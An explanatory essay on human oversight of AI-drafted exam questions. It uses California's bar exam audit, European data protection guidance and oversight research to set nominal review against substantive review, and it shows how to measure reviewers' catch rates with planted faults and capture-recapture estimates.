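The State Bar began to change its procedures before the audit appeared. In April 2025 it separated exam development from exam administration and created the post of director of exam development. In June the Committee of Bar Examiners adopted a policy for choosing panellists, which the Supreme Court approved in December. Panellists must now have held a law licence, be in good standing wherever they are licensed, and show that they know the material they will review. The State Bar must also recruit them through a broad public call.

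The Committee also approved a plan to recruit 21 subject experts, three per subject. The State Bar had proposed in its April petition that two experts review each item and that a third decide if they disagreed. More than 110 law teachers applied in just over a week, so a shortage of willing experts does not explain why the February exam had only one.

Since November 2025, the State Bar's framework for generative AI has required the Board to approve any use of AI to draft bar exam questions. This requirement would have exposed the decision to use AI, which nobody reported in 2024. It does not by itself improve the review of AI-drafted questions after the Board gives its approval.

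The auditor made six recommendations, and the State Bar agreed with all of them, although it disputed some findings. Four concern the way it develops items:

- settle the topics and their proportions before anyone starts writing
- put every item through the same review, whatever its source, with enough time to make and check corrections before the exam
- separate contractors' roles, with independent review and approval
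- define which changes to exam development are substantial, and require staff to take them to senior leaders and the governing bodies

The other two recommendations cover requests outside a vendor's contract and the testing of new exam components. The recommendation on reporting substantial changes is due by January 2027, and the other five are due by December 2026. All six were marked as pending in the status list that accompanied the California State Auditor's July 2026 report. The State Bar must report on its progress after 60 days, six months and a year.

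Some of these changes may never be needed. The State Bar has asked the Supreme Court to adopt the NCBE's NextGen Uniform Bar Exam from July 2028, and the court was still considering the request when the audit appeared. If the court agrees and does not add a California section, the State Bar will stop developing its own multiple-choice questions for the bar exam. The State Bar has said it will separate contractors' roles only if the court orders it to develop its own exam or a California section.

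## What separates substantive from nominal oversight

Showing that someone read the draft is not enough to establish oversight. A panel process and an expert review were both in place for California's AI-drafted items before the exam, but the panels could not block an item, and the expert's last corrections came after staff had printed the materials.

Oversight is nominal if an organisation assigns and records reviews but reviewers have little power to find or stop faults. It is substantive if reviewers can find faults and have the authority and time to act on them, and if the organisation can show that they do. Both kinds can produce the same records of names, dates and approvals. Even a conscientious expert can offer little more than nominal oversight when given two days to review 400 items.

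### More than a token gesture

European data protection authorities faced the problem of nominal oversight before language models were common. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing, and an organisation might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve". Under the authorities' guidelines, which *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes, fabricated human involvement does not count, and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The consultation paper acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined meaningful human intervention.

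Article 22 does not apply to drafting an item, because drafting decides nothing about a particular person. Its test for human involvement is still easy to adapt to item review. The relevant data include the blueprint and the source that supports the key, and changing the result means rejecting or correcting the item.

The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators, says in its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) that overseers should have a clear role, a reasonable workload and no fear of repercussions. It adds that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can get a remedy only after they have felt the effects of a decision. By that standard, rescoring an exam after candidates have received their results is a poor substitute for catching the fault earlier.

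The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a case of experts without authority in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise GCSE and A-level grades from schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS calls this kind of involvement symbolic rather than substantive.

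### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight. They consider an overseer effective if and only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | The overseer... | An item reviewer who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | can make a real difference to the system or its effects | A panellist whose objections staff may ignore |
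| Epistemic access | knows enough about the situation and about what would reduce the risk | A generalist who has never heard of the exception that makes the key wrong |
| Self-control | can choose an action and carry it through | A reader too exhausted to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due | A manager whose bonus depends on filling the item bank by Friday |

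Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence. A "reject" button is a pseudo-option if the rejected item goes back into the queue until another reviewer approves it.

Reviewers' intentions depend heavily on their employer. The EDPS describes how advisers in Polish job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. A testing organisation that rewards reviewers for the number of items they approve each week gives them a similar incentive to approve items without proper review.

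Sterz and colleagues say that the first three conditions in the table also make a person morally responsible. If they are right, an organisation can't make a powerless reviewer responsible for an item by collecting their signature.

The four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. The conditions also describe only the overseer, so an expert could meet all four and find every fault while an outsider would have no way of knowing. The definition of substantive oversight therefore includes a demonstration.

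Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, but no provision expressly requires them to exercise it. The lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło, in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, considers this an essential defect. He argues from the Act's aims that deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure oversight. This is surely the better reading, because the literal one would let a deployer appoint an overseer who never checks the system's work.

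### The case against relying on review

Some critics doubt that better rules for reviewers would solve the problem. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people oversee algorithms poorly, and that requiring them to do so creates false security and lets vendors and agencies shirk accountability. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, adds an account of who gets the blame. Neither wrote about exams, but their arguments can be combined and applied to item drafting:

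1. Review protects candidates only if reviewers find a fault in time to act on it.
2. Reviewers find only some of the faults.
3. A model drafts faster than people can read, so each draft gets less attention.
4. A sign-off shifts blame to the reviewer without giving the reviewer power over the system.
5. A review requirement can therefore legitimise a drafting system that is not good enough to use.

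A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

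When an exam goes wrong, an investigator can easily find out who approved a faulty item, but the decision to order a thousand drafts in two weeks may not be in any file. Overseers without power may not even feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice.

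A similar objection applies to European law, which repeatedly places humans "in the loop". A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that these safeguards often risk giving the appearance of oversight without its substance.

### How far the argument holds for test items

Reviewers usually have enough time to find faults, provided the organisation has other items to use. The operators at Three Mile Island had to act within minutes, but reviewers can keep a doubtful item in the bank until next year without harming anyone. Even after the exam, staff can leave such an item out of the scores.

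Reviewers miss some faults, but they do not have to find every one if other checks follow. If 200 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of those, 80 get through. A field test that exposes half of the 80 leaves 40. The two checks miss some of the same faults, though, because an outdated answer key can fool both the reviewers and the strongest candidates.

Testing organisations relied on expert review for decades. Human writers produced plenty of bad items in that time, but few people concluded that the review was a sham. A sceptic can fairly answer that experts also wrote those drafts, so that good record does not automatically carry over to machine-written ones.

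Fast drafting overloads reviewers only if the organisation lets it. An exam that needs 200 items and 50 reserves, with half of all drafts rejected, requires 500 drafts, however many the model could produce. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload for each shift. The difficulty is that once a model has made drafting cheap, reading becomes the largest remaining cost, and a manager who adopted the model to save money will want to cut it.

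An organisation can also give its reviewers real power, for example by letting them halt the use of a model without fear of reprisal, which the EDPS checklist calls "stop-the-line" authority. The checklist also calls for root-cause analysis after a failure, so that the organisation doesn't just look for someone to blame. California is encouraging in this respect because the auditor criticised the State Bar's process and did not single out its expert. But accountability can also discourage objections. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave its output alone if they think they could not explain their decision well.

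The conclusion that human review can legitimise poor systems is hardest to rebut when an organisation uses review as a reason not to test its model. The Global Privacy Assembly says that oversight cannot adequately remedy a fundamentally flawed system. The EDPS adds that a system should not go into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

That rule is too strict for item drafting, since it would exclude most models and probably most human item writers. A wrongly refused benefit can harm someone before anyone corrects the error, while a rejected draft takes up only the reviewer's time. It would be fairer to compare the faults that remain after review in AI-drafted and human-drafted items.

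Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could adopt the system only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification through a democratic process. A licensing authority could adapt this by measuring its reviewers' catch rate before any AI-drafted item counts, and by publishing the result. The sceptical argument is convincing against organisations that have no such evidence, but it doesn't show that review of test items must fail.

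### Fixed deadlines and items written during the test

Most of these replies assume that the organisation can wait or has a fixed set of items, which isn't always the case.

| Reply | If the exam date cannot move | If a model writes items during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a doubtful item | Works only with reserve items | Fails |
| Field-test it first | Fails if no sitting comes before the exam | Fails for the individual item |
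| Drop it from scoring | Works, within the limits of the blueprint | Works only if someone notices the fault |
| Generate fewer drafts | Works if planned early | Fails, because candidates set the demand |
| Rely on established expert review | Works if experts have enough time | Fails for the individual item |

An organisation with a fixed test date can still protect itself by preparing reserve items and deciding in advance when it would fall back on older or purchased ones, an option California gave up.

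Items that a model writes during the test are much harder to oversee. (This excludes tests that select items live from a bank that experts have already reviewed.) The candidate sees the item moments after the model writes it, and perhaps nobody else ever will. No expert reads the item first, and one answer is not enough to calculate its discrimination, so there is no statistical check either.

The Global Privacy Assembly accepts that individual monitoring is sometimes impracticable and suggests analysing samples instead. Suppose 100,000 candidates each answer 20 generated items, and 0.5% of the 2 million items are faulty. Experts reviewing a 1% sample would read 20,000 items and could expect to find at most about 100 of the 10,000 faulty ones. That is enough to estimate the fault rate and stop a bad generator, but it does not help most of the candidates who received the other 9,900. The EDPS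 makes the same objection to sampling in general, because reviewers look at decisions that have already taken effect, and people outside the sample may never learn of an error.

Wojdyło's legal analysis supports the same conclusion. He thinks a person must be able to assess each irreversible output before it takes effect, but later checks of selected outputs may be enough where reversal is possible. An exam score can be corrected, but a university place lost in the meantime often can't be recovered. For a high-stakes test, it is safer to let the model vary templates that experts have reviewed and candidates have tried, and to keep free generation for practice tests.

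### Does machine screening count as human oversight?

Suppose experts write the rules for an acceptable item and choose the threshold for flagging a draft. A second model then applies those rules to every draft, and people read only the drafts it flags. The organisation might call this human oversight because people made the policy.

There is a case for having a model screen drafted items before experts review them. Wojdyło describes a "human-in-command" model, in which people supervise a system as a whole and decide when to use it without following each output. Sterz and colleagues note that preselecting outputs can help overseers by letting them concentrate on fewer cases. A screening model doesn't tire, and it may find faults that a hurried expert would miss. An organisation can also test it on thousands of items with known faults, more than a panel could reasonably review.

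The argument against it starts with the Act's requirement that natural persons oversee high-risk systems. In Principle takes this to mean that machines may support an overseer but cannot replace the overseer's own awareness of what the system is doing. The person who wrote the screening policy knows nothing about a particular item that passed. If the screen fails to recognise a new kind of fault, nobody will be looking for it. The screen may also make some of the same errors as the drafting model, and published screening results are far from perfect even on human-written items.

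Much of the disagreement comes from using "oversight" to mean both supervising the drafting process and reviewing individual items. People who set the policy, inspect samples and can switch off the screen oversee the process, but they have not reviewed the items that passed unread, however accurate the screen is. An organisation that uses this arrangement should not tell candidates that experts checked every question. The EDPS describes one proposal under which institutions would disclose whether their human oversight relies on AI and, if so, with what data and methods.

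People can read every item in a fixed 200-item exam, so machine approval should not replace human approval there. With a bank of 50,000 items, screening combined with expert review of samples may find more faults than a rushed reading of the whole bank. This approach could be an excellent safeguard, but it would not amount to human review of each item.

### Measuring review with planted faults

The deliberately flawed items that help train reviewers can also be used to measure the share of faults they catch, because the organisation knows how many faults there are. The Global Privacy Assembly calls a similar test "secret shopping". In X-ray screening, according to the EDPS, software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells operators whether they missed one, which also keeps them alert.

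If reviewers catch 26 of 40 planted faults, the estimated catch rate p is 26/40, or 65%. The usual approximation for a 95% range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of planted faults. Here the square root is about 0.075, so the range runs from roughly 50% to 80%. Narrowing it to five points on either side would take about 350 planted faults, which is a lot of work for a small organisation.

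The width of the range matters because it changes the estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose the same reviewers find 130 real faults in a large batch of drafts. If they catch 65% of faults, the batch contained about 200 and about 70 remain. If they catch 50%, 130 remain, and if they catch 80%, about 33 remain.

The catch rate also depends on the mix of planted faults. The 26 faults caught might include 18 of 20 obviously wrong answer keys but only 8 of 20 outdated rules. If the model's real faults are mostly outdated rules, the relevant catch rate is closer to 40% than to 65%. The organisation should therefore base the planted faults on errors its own model has made and report the results by type. Because a reviewer who rejects every item would catch all 40 faults, the organisation also has to count how many sound items reviewers reject.

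Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. Planting faulty items in the ordinary queue avoids this, but the software must then keep those items out of the live bank even if a reviewer approves them.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

A second method uses real faults instead of planted ones. Two reviewers read the same drafts separately, and other experts check their objections. Suppose the first reviewer has found 30 confirmed faults and the second 24, with 18 in common.

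1. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different faults.
2. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, which suggests a catch rate of 60%.
3. If the second reviewer caught 60% of all the faults, and that came to 24, there were about 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40.
4. About 4 faults therefore remain unseen.

The general formula multiplies the two reviewers' totals and divides by the overlap, which gives 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the number of unseen faults anywhere from zero to about nine.

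The larger danger is that the reviewers share blind spots. If the drafts also contained 12 faults based on a recent change in the law that neither reviewer had heard of, there would be 52 faults and 16 would remain, but the reviewers' totals and the estimate would stay the same. Four remaining faults is therefore best read as a minimum when both reviewers have similar training.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer mainly checks keys and the other mainly looks for bias, they will find few faults in common, and the formula will overestimate how many they both missed. Dividing the work this way may find more faults, but it makes the estimate unreliable. An organisation can do both by giving the two reviewers the same task on a sample and different tasks on the rest. Planted faults can help reveal blind spots the reviewers share, provided that someone with different knowledge designs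 them.

### Why a high rejection rate proves little

The number of rejected drafts is the easiest figure to collect, and it can be badly misleading. Take 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are faulty, and two reviewers:

| | Rejects at random | Reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts rejected | 300 | 150 |
| Faulty drafts among them | 60 | 140 |
| Faulty drafts still in the bank | 140 of 700 (20%) | 60 of 850 (7%) |

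The first reviewer rejects twice as many drafts but leaves the proportion of faulty items unchanged. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who distrust a system, or are overconfident in themselves, override accurate or fair outputs.

A low rejection rate is also hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about the officers' independent judgement. For test items, an independent rereading of both approved and rejected drafts can settle the question. Managers should also avoid setting a rejection target, since a reviewer can meet it without reading the drafts.

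### Why inspectors will find compliance hard to test

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect inspections to fall between checklists and experiments. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass without its overseers finding an error. In an experiment, researchers test effectiveness directly by recording which errors overseers detect while working with the system. However, this takes money and specialist skills, and the results may not carry over to other settings.

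Neither approach works well where nobody can say what the right answer is. A system cannot satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once, and it is hard to establish whether an overseer understands a model's limitations. Langer and his co-authors warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if the organisation explains its choices only afterwards. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by starting with a checklist and adding an experiment when the answers are unclear.

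Langer and his co-authors wrote a position paper with no data of its own. Test items are an easier case than many they have in mind, because most items have a key that experts can verify, so an inspector can plant a wrong one and see whether reviewers catch it. Judgements about cultural bias or the skill an item measures are harder to check, because qualified reviewers may reasonably disagree. The paper also does not specify how often an organisation should repeat its tests of oversight. For item review, a new model, a new group of reviewers or a new subject would each be a good reason to measure the catch rate again.
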